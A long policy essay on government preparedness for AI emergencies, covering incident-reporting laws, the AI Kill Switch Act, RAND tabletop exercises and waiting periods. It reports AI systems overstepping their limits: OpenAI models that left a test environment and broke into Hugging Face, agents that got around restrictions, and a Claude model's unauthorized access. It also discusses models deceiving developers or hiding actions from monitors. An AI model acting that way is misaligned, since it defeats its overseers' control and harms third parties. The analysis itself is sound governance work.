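The July break-in does not fit a three-day limit either. Any account fixed within 72 hours of Hugging Face's disclosure would have left out OpenAI's part in the attack, which the company admitted two days after those 72 hours ended. Ten days after the admission, Nvidia's alliance and the campaign groups were still drawing opposite lessons from the attack. First impressions probably matter, but a group that treats 72 hours as a deadline may rush out a wrong explanation.

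### False alarms, and hoping for a disaster

The memo's author accepts that a group which wrongly declares an emergency damages the credibility of every other group, but replies that fear of looking foolish will make most people act too late rather than too early. That may be true of cautious people, but the most alarmed group feels this fear least, and one such group is enough to do the damage. Research on tornado warnings suggests that the damage can be serious. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms.

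It may also be hard to tell when to use the runbook. When the memo appeared online after the July break-in, one reader asked whether the moment had already come. Another answered that a real one would look more like the crash of 1929 or the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that warning shots are unlikely to be clear, but argues that they will be more helpful if people start preparing now. A group could reduce the risk of a false alarm by agreeing before a crisis on what evidence it would need and who outside the group should check it.

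People who prepare to use a crisis can also seem to want one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an online post by people who want an immediate halt to frontier development, explains the temptation to hope for a crisis. AI does far less harm today than they expect from future systems, so many people are waiting for more evidence, which a limited disaster might provide. Naomi Klein made a similar charge in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), where she used Milton Friedman's remark about ideas that are lying around to accuse free-market economists of exploiting disasters.

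Everyone who gives this advice denies wanting a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree without a crisis. The post on preparing for warning shots says that nobody should try to cause a warning shot and that no strategy should depend on one. There is no reason to doubt them, but a group that expects to win only after a disaster still has a motive to exaggerate small incidents.

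Publishing a draft early and campaigning for it straight away works better than adding a disclaimer, because opponents can find its faults before anyone is frightened and the public can see that the group wanted the same thing before the crisis. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan did this in June, releasing a draft seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Officials had reportedly discussed export controls on Anthropic before June 12 but did not publish their plans, so the company's users learned of them only when the models stopped working.

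### Rehearsing an attack that nobody can trace

Exercises are the closest thing to a test of what officials would need in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that the research organization RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. For two hours, participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response.

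In the first round, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second round, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

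What the players wanted to do depended almost entirely on whom they blamed:

- If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan.
- If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before it spread.

A government could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help in the same week. A detailed plan for any one of these attacks could therefore make things much worse if officials had misread the cause.

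The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested defending essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots. Hugging Face similarly stopped the intruder in July before learning whose agent it was. Such plans are the best answer to the worry about preparing for the wrong crisis.

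Britain's experience in 2020 suggests the worry is justified. In 2024 its official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had planned for influenza, and it virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy as soon as the new virus arrived.

The players also asked for backup systems, secure communications, people who could analyse an AI model quickly, and a private channel to Beijing, none of which a document could provide during a crisis. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines on a large scale, because private companies own them and foreign firms make many of them. In two of the runs, some players raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring an off switch in every connected product.

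Players in all four runs met a crisis without a plan and, unsurprisingly, wished they had one. The exercise cannot show that a plan would have led to better decisions. Smith and colleagues intend to give some future players ready-made playbooks, which would be a fairer test, especially if other players faced the same attack without them.

According to the report, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, so the group also differed from a typical cabinet. Nobody played the companies whose machines the group wanted to switch off, or the Chinese officials whose help it wanted.

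RAND has used the format elsewhere. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Even if the plans from such sessions turn out to be wrong, officials meet people they may have to call in an emergency, and the wildfire studies suggest that this helps in the first hours.

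### No agreed definition of the emergency

Officials would also have to recognize an emergency before they could use a plan. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), examines cases in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system that acts on its own. It found no shared definition of such an event, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and regularly practise procedures for raising the alarm, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. It also warns that containment may fail if the system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices.

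Gruetzemacher (2026) also complains that very little research covers what to do after people lose control of an AI system, compared with research on preventing it. In July, though, even a good response plan could not have helped OpenAI until someone there understood that its own models were responsible.

Some governments have at least listed AI as a possible emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This listing means ministries should prepare, but it does not establish who should shut down which systems.

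*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by an aid worker with five years in emergency response, describes the "cluster system" that humanitarian agencies set up after their poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The system gives each job, such as shelter, health or telecommunications, a lead agency that keeps staff and supplies ready. This settles in advance who does what, whatever the disaster. The paper proposes that governments name AI emergency contacts reachable at any hour and hold regular drills. Both measures are cheap, and neither requires predicting the next crisis. The paper also recommends that governments check whether their emergency powers cover AI systems, but warns that authoritarian leaders could abuse any new powers.

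### Prepare the government, postpone the rules

If nobody can predict the crisis, governments could invest in their general ability to respond instead of in a particular response. *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest case for this. Radical optionality means avoiding heavy regulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal authority to regulate well later.

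The argument for preparing early depends on four assumptions. The first is that AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. The third is that governments will have to oversee them in some way because of their military uses. The fourth is that building a competent office to do this takes years, so a government that waits for proof will start too late. This last assumption matters most when deadlines are short, because a ministry can draft an order in a night but cannot recruit and train model testers that quickly.

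The measures they propose include:

- requiring developers to report test results and security measures to the government;
- protecting employees who warn officials about serious dangers;
- paying for more government and independent testing of models;
- helping companies protect their model weights from theft;
- hiring more technical experts than the government needs at present.

Winter and Bullock consider the reporting burden on companies trivial. They say a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

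Winter and Bullock also give a good reason not to rely on a finished bill. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Anyone who had saved SB 1047 for the next emergency would have had a bill that didn't cover DeepSeek's model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such definitions and update them. This makes the law last longer but, as they acknowledge, gives unelected officials more power.

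Government experts would also make officials less dependent on whoever brings the only draft or evidence. If officials had been able to test Fable's weakness themselves on June 12 and explain the results, they would have depended less on Amazon's account and Anthropic's reply. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) similarly recommends that the US government improve its ability to detect AI risks, adapt its policies and manage incidents.

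The drawback is that if a government postpones writing the rules until the danger is obvious, officials may draft them in the week when outsiders have the least chance to take part. Winter and Bullock partly address this by supporting conditional rules, which legislators pass in advance but take effect only if a stated event occurs.

They are less convincing about cost. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of helping with so important a change would justify the money. That holds only if the worst outcome is wasted money, and a stronger agency could also do harm. They discuss this danger, comparing it to giving the government a hammer, which might lead it to see nails everywhere. They answer that most of their measures provide information, not power, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider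 emergency powers, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of how a government can abuse such powers.

Keeping emergency powers off the list is wise, but supervision by elected politicians is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In both of the government's disputes with Anthropic, the pressure came from the White House and the cabinet. An agency that answered to them would have had little power to restrain them, though it might have given judges and members of Congress better evidence of whether the danger was real.

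Finding the staff may be the hardest part, because private employers can pay AI experts many times a government salary. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest, among other things, a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Many of these experts would work for the companies in the dispute or for their rivals, as the researchers who found the weakness in Fable did. The government would therefore need to decide beforehand which of them could advise on what.

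## Incident rules that fix in advance who must act

In June 2026, American officials had a legal power to use against Anthropic but no agreed way of deciding whether one weakness in one model justified it. An incident protocol settles such questions early. It is a procedure, fixed in advance, for who reports, who decides and what may be done when an AI system fails. A complete one has five parts:

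- a trigger, which is the condition that puts the protocol into force;
- a report, with a deadline and a named recipient;
- a decider, who may act on the report;
- permitted measures, from slowing a model down to switching it off;
- a review, in which somebody else checks the decision and, from time to time, the rule.

If a rule has no trigger, officials depend on whoever happens to call them, as they did in June. If it names no decider, the report may not lead to any action. Three American states and the European Union now have rules with some of these parts, and bills in Congress would add others.

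### Three state laws and a European code

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

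The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, cuts the 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. Illinois set the same limit in SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Mintz's monthly report *AI* (2026).

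The European Union has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with it. Companies that do not sign the code must show compliance in another way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules with the American and Chinese ones. Under the code, a developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

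| Rule | Deadline for the report | Who receives it | What officials may order after an incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing specified | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing specified | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
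| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Nothing specified | $3 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act and code | 2 days, 5 days or longer, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Limits on a model's sale, or its withdrawal | 3% of yearly sales |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | 15 days | The secretary of homeland security | Anything up to a complete shutdown | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |

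The state offices can review a report and pass it to other officials, but they can't order a company to do anything to its model. The three laws are rules for informing the government, and someone else must then decide what to do.

New York's law also has a requirement that is easy to meet. Every large developer must give the state the names of a first, second and third contact, so officials would not have to spend the first hours of an incident finding out whom to call.

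All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws, and California will publish only an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027. This confidentiality is reasonable because a report may describe a flaw that attackers could use. But it also means the developer and a few officials may know about an incident long before campaign groups or small firms do. A reporting rule could give people who already have contacts in government an even greater advantage.

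### Why the July break-in probably did not count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version lawmakers printed before the signing, repeats California's list of four kinds:

- someone gets at a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
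- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning roughly that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

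OpenAI certainly lost control of its models when they broke into Hugging Face in July. But nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's first investigation found that the intruder had reached only limited internal datasets and some credentials. The remaining ground is deception, which requires no injury. It is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI by leaving their test environment through an unknown software flaw. The exception for tests might not have protected the company, because it had set out to measure hacking, not deceit. But a state would still have had to show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

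Covino and colleagues conclude that the break-in likely fell below the threshold in all three states. They add that even a reportable incident obliges a company to send little more than a summary. (New York's law was not yet in force in July, and Illinois's governor had signed SB 315 only five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.)

The same definition excludes most model thefts. If thieves copied a developer's strongest model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was injured, and by then the copies could have spread as widely as LLaMA's did. California's legislators considered a wider definition, because SB 53's whistleblower section also covers a theft of weights that only damages property.

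Officials would not have learned of the July attack any sooner under a lower threshold. OpenAI admitted its part on July 21, a day after realizing it, while New York's reporting deadline would have been July 23 and California's August 4. But a threshold low enough to cover what an OpenAI team saw in late May, when agents were getting around their restrictions, might have given officials a warning several weeks before the attack.

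California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must deal with models that get around oversight inside the company. If OpenAI broke its framework in July, the state's attorney general could also sue, but for no more than $1 million per violation.

### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

The European Commission has more power than the states, but it has moved slowly. In mid-October, twelve weeks after OpenAI's admission, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and a Claude model's unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the companies had already volunteered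 some documents, but the office judged them insufficient.

According to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December and could open them that month or in January (relayed in Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the attacks had hit any organization based in the EU.

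The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the matter, cited by Stanciuc, counter that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both sides can cite the Act, which exempts testing before a model goes on the market but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment, but the models ended up on another company's live servers.

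The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, after both companies had disclosed the incidents, so some delay was natural. But almost five months after the break-in, the Commission had still not decided whether its rules applied. Choosing the decision-maker in advance saved less time than it might have because nobody had settled what would trigger the rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

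Of the American texts, the bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23 comes closest to a full protocol. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to comply if it met three conditions:

- it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices;
- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
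- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

A company that only publishes open weights would probably be exempt, and it would have nothing to switch off anyway.

The bill would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a system down, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown order, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition would cover much ordinary misbehaviour.

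An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary of homeland security acts through the director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.
2. If the secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown.
3. The company obeys, preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns users as far as it can, and confirms that it has done so.
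4. CISA checks that the company has complied, and the secretary sends Congress a report.
5. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

This is still fast, but more people would have to know about the decision than in June, when the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic without any other department's formal approval. The company would also have a fixed route of appeal.

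However, the bill would probably not have changed what happened in June. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires a finding that an incident has already occurred. Officials in June had evidence of a weakness in Fable's safeguards, not of an incident. Nothing in the bill would have stopped them from using export controls instead, and a protocol restrains officials only if they can't easily choose a power with fewer conditions.

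### A test that might not count

Each kind of incident is covered only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation, so the event that helped promote the bill might not qualify for a shutdown order.

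The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not part of. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase. Some exemption is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a developer might test less if it had to report every instance. Exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would protect honest testing while still requiring developers to report incidents like the July break-in.

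The bill's date probably explains the gap. The text on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI's admission. Lieu and Moran therefore had a draft before the public knew of the break-in, and did not have to write the bill in the two days between the admission and its introduction. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) names two advocacy groups that already backed the bill, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, and reports that Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June. The kill switch bill is one of the better examples of a pre-drafted option in the July response, though it has the usual weakness of having been written with a different event in mind.

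### The FRONTIER Act and the state of both bills

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, mostly concerns the months before an incident. It would require developers to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and report incidents. The Kill Switch Act is mainly about the hours after an incident, when someone has to decide whether a model keeps running. The two bills would fit together fairly well, since an official deciding on a shutdown would want to see the company's plan and latest audit. But neither is clear about containment during tests. The Kill Switch Act may exempt tests altogether, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced had no explicit containment rules.

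Neither bill seems close to passing. Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that the Kill Switch Act had to get "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but there is no sign that the House had voted on either bill by early December.

### China's four phases

China is adapting a general emergency system to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness;
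- monitoring and early warning;
- response and rescue;
- recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The levels let officials respond to a small failure without treating it as a catastrophe. This is an advantage over the American state laws, under which an incident either counts or does not.

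But most Chinese rules concern content and ordinary security, not disasters. For the first two phases, Zhang and colleagues propose frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. A company might promise, for example, to restrict access if tests show that its model could help a novice build a biological weapon. China already makes developers register public models and assess their security before release. The proposal would make registration depend on having such a policy and passing tests for catastrophic risks.

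They argue that thresholds set in advance would trigger planned safeguards automatically and avoid "the chaos of formulating responses during a crisis". This is the strongest argument for any protocol, but it holds only if the company does not change the threshold. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and eight had not done so, including all three from China. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its own policy a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such policies into law. California has done so with SB 53, but the law still lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

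The policies also do little for the last two phases. For those, Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending access to dangerous models, calling in pre-vetted outside experts from government or independent organizations, and investigating afterwards without assigning blame, so that staff speak honestly.

Chinese officials had a small test of their system early in 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through companies and local governments. Regulators warned that it might delete important data by mistake and moved fast to restrict it at state-owned firms and government agencies. They had direct authority over those users, so the case is better evidence about the value of authority than about the four phases.

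### Who wins the contest to write the rules

Under a protocol, groups compete beforehand over its wording instead of scrambling during the crisis, and organized groups may win that contest too. A legislative analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Encode also joined other groups in writing to Congress after the July break-in. So in California a coalition organized beforehand, working outside government, got much of what it wanted without a disaster.

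Other states then used SB 53's text as a starting point. New York had passed its own law in 2025, but legislators replaced it with one that repeats whole passages of SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version kept the 72-hour rule but dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to use the same template. Finishing a draft first evidently helps even when nobody faces a deadline.

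Because the three states share one definition of an incident, they also share its mistakes, and the July break-in probably fell below the threshold in all of them. If New York had written its own definition instead of copying one, its law might have covered the break-in.

A contest that lasts months still gives latecomers chances that a Friday deadline does not, and it gives opponents time too. Supporters of outside audits lost in New York, but Illinois required them a few months later. Mintz reports that leaders of House Democrats' AI group came out against the 269-page federal draft within hours of its release in June, and many observers doubted that it would leave committee.

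But legislatures also have short deadlines. California's Assembly made major amendments to SB 53 on September 5, 2025, and the governor signed it on September 29. New York's negotiators also settled their changes at the last minute. People who were already involved probably had the advantage in those final weeks, much as they would in a crisis. Unlike in a crisis, though, nobody was frightened, and everyone else could read the earlier drafts.

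### The wrong incident and the untested switch

Legislators wrote the state laws for the disasters they imagined, with dozens of people dead or a billion dollars lost. Rules written in response to the events of July could easily make the opposite mistake, covering escapes from test environments in great detail but omitting stolen weights.

Setting a low threshold for reports and a high one for orders can reduce the risk, because a needless report takes a few hours of work while a needless shutdown can stop thousands of businesses. The Kill Switch Act uses one list of incidents for both, so widening the list to catch more early warnings would also widen the government's power to switch models off. Covino and colleagues suggest asking developers how often a model has acted outside its authorized boundary, for example by using credentials that nobody gave it. Acting outside that boundary would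 be a good trigger for reports, because it depends on what the model did and not on how much harm followed. However, agencies would need people who could read and check many more reports.

Regular review could correct a bad trigger, but the present arrangements either leave out the trigger or start late. Starting in 2027, a California department must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but not to the definition of an incident. The Kill Switch Act has the same omission. New York and Illinois let officials propose any change, but their first reports are not due until 2028 and 2029.

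A protocol can also fail because nobody has practised it. Neither SB 53 nor the Kill Switch Act requires a drill. The Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut a model down, but CISA would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. Hospitals, banks and other users would need a substitute during a shutdown, and TechRepublic advises them to work out now which tasks could move to another provider or an older model.

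Zhang and colleagues recommend regular exercises that replay past incidents and near misses. The June order would be a good first case. Rehearsing it for an afternoon would probably have shown officials that Anthropic could not block foreigners from two models without blocking everyone.

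## Waiting periods before a decision takes effect

An incident protocol can specify who may act and still let them act within an afternoon, before most of the people affected have heard of the problem. Another remedy is a compulsory wait before the decision takes effect. If a newcomer needs fourteen days to find allies and draft a text, a wait of a few weeks should give them time to take part, though this depends on what has to wait.

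### Three kinds of delay

- **A cooling-off period** comes before a decision or before it takes effect. American agencies, for example, must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it binds anyone.
- **A sunset clause** lets a measure bind at once but gives it an expiry date.
- **A hold** keeps a developer from releasing a finished model, or from using it for some purpose, until a set time has passed.

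A cooling-off period helps late organizers most, because they can read the text while someone can still change it. A sunset clause also lets them be heard, but only after the measure has been in force for a while. A hold usually doesn't help them, because the public may not even know the model exists. The extra time goes to the developer's staff and perhaps to some government testers.

Cooling-off periods tend to have exceptions for emergencies, so they protect people least in a crisis. Governor Cuomo waived New York's three-day wait so that the gun law of January 2013 could pass sooner, and the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026 without the usual public comment.

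### Ninety days, then thirty

The best-documented dispute over the length of a waiting period concerned a hold before the release of AI models. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, officials spent weeks on an executive order that would have let developers submit their strongest models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but he called off the signing when executives were already travelling to the ceremony (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

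David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, phoned Trump that day, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Earlier in the week Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. He now argued that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

Supporters of testing had also organized, but they failed to preserve the 90-day period. That week more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The next day the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing.

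The order came back within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that they could not put off a framework forever. Trump approved a new version on June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next day.

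The main change was to shorten the window from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory.

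The government may get fewer than 30 days of early access to a model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers give officials access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they share a model with other trusted partners, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The order does not require developers to wait for test results before releasing a model, and one clause rules out compulsory licensing. Chatham House also objects that restrictions just before release do nothing to slow the development of stronger models.

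The longest known hold after the order delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by about two weeks while CAISI ran more tests. Lau and colleagues report that when the company released the models in July, an official insisted that no permission "is required or granted". The hold was probably due more to the export controls on Anthropic than to the order.

### Who used the extra time

Twelve days passed between the cancelled ceremony and the signing. As far as the reporting shows, only officials, AI executives and Sacks shaped the text in that time, and the review window shrank by two thirds. On this evidence, the delay gave an organized lobby more time to influence the text but did little for outsiders.

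The case is an imperfect test, however. Sacks did not need twelve days, since the calls of May 21 worked within hours. The industry was also divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the 90-day version. And the signers of the open letter got a weak order instead of none, though there is no evidence that their letter helped revive it.

Many outsiders joined the argument during the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic. They may have had little effect on the terms, since Anthropic did the bargaining, but they knew what decision they were opposing. In May, by contrast, officials had briefed the leading AI companies on the draft order, while most other people had to rely on leaks.

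The difference suggests that publicity matters more than the number of days. A longer deadline gives a newcomer time to finish a text, but not access to the president. Publishing the draft on the first day of a wait and requiring officials to answer objections in writing would probably help outsiders more than doubling the wait. Organized lobbies would also use this process well, but they would have to make some of their case in public.

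### Contain first, decide later

The main objection to waiting is that some harms spread within hours. If a model's weights leaked, a cooling-off period would help only the people copying them. Waiting would also help attackers exploit software flaws. In June CISA told federal civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within 72 hours, because AI tools had shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attacks. A 30-day wait before such repairs would give attackers 27 more days. Lau and colleagues note that an early version of Mythos found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month.

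The usual reply is to split the decision in two. Officials contain the danger immediately under a short-term order, then settle the lasting rules later, when more people can take part.

The June controls on Anthropic did only half of this. They took effect at once but had no end date, so if the talks had failed, the models would have stayed offline. If the letter had included a 14-day sunset clause, the controls would have lapsed on June 26 unless the Commerce Department reissued them, and officials would have been the ones who needed an agreement by a certain date. In the agenda-setter model, the clause would have changed the fallback. Anthropic might then have promised less, which is a real drawback if the weakness was as serious as officials believed.

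Splitting the decision works only if officials can undo the first half. They can switch a model back on, though its customers may have left by then. They can't restore deleted weights, and withdrawing an accusation won't save a small company it has already ruined.

Expiry dates also have a mixed record. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent. Section 702, the law under which American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, came up for renewal in 2026. In April Congress extended it by 45 days to leave time for a deal, and Senate negotiators were reportedly close to agreeing on a three-year renewal with modest reforms. The talks broke down when Trump appointed an acting intelligence director whom Democrats distrusted. The House rejected a further three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed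 on June 12.

The lapse was hardly a victory for privacy campaigners, since the fight was largely about the appointment and officials expected to continue the surveillance until March 2027 under certifications they already had. It may have been easier to vote for because so little would stop that night. An emergency AI order with a sunset clause should therefore state what ends on the expiry date, and preferably give the power to renew it to someone other than the official who issued it.

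### Fourteen days and six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has started to impose waits on itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. It proposes a law that would bar a developer from using a significantly stronger new model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait.

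In the meantime, Anthropic will try a shorter wait "as an experiment". For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

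The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these delays through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Six weeks shrinks to a few days because the rest of the company's research continues. The waits before using new models do more:

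| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate in the 14-day row depends on the waiting requirement staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The group generously assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But the ranking of the measures is plausible even if the numbers are wrong, because the delays from a wait that recurs with every model accumulate, unlike the delay from a single late start.

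Lifland welcomes the 14 days partly as practice, but wants a much longer wait and an international agreement to slow down. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models remain before the company loses control, and multiplies:

6 × 14 = 84 days

Less than three months, Häggström argues, is a feeble offer from someone who could stop building the technology altogether.

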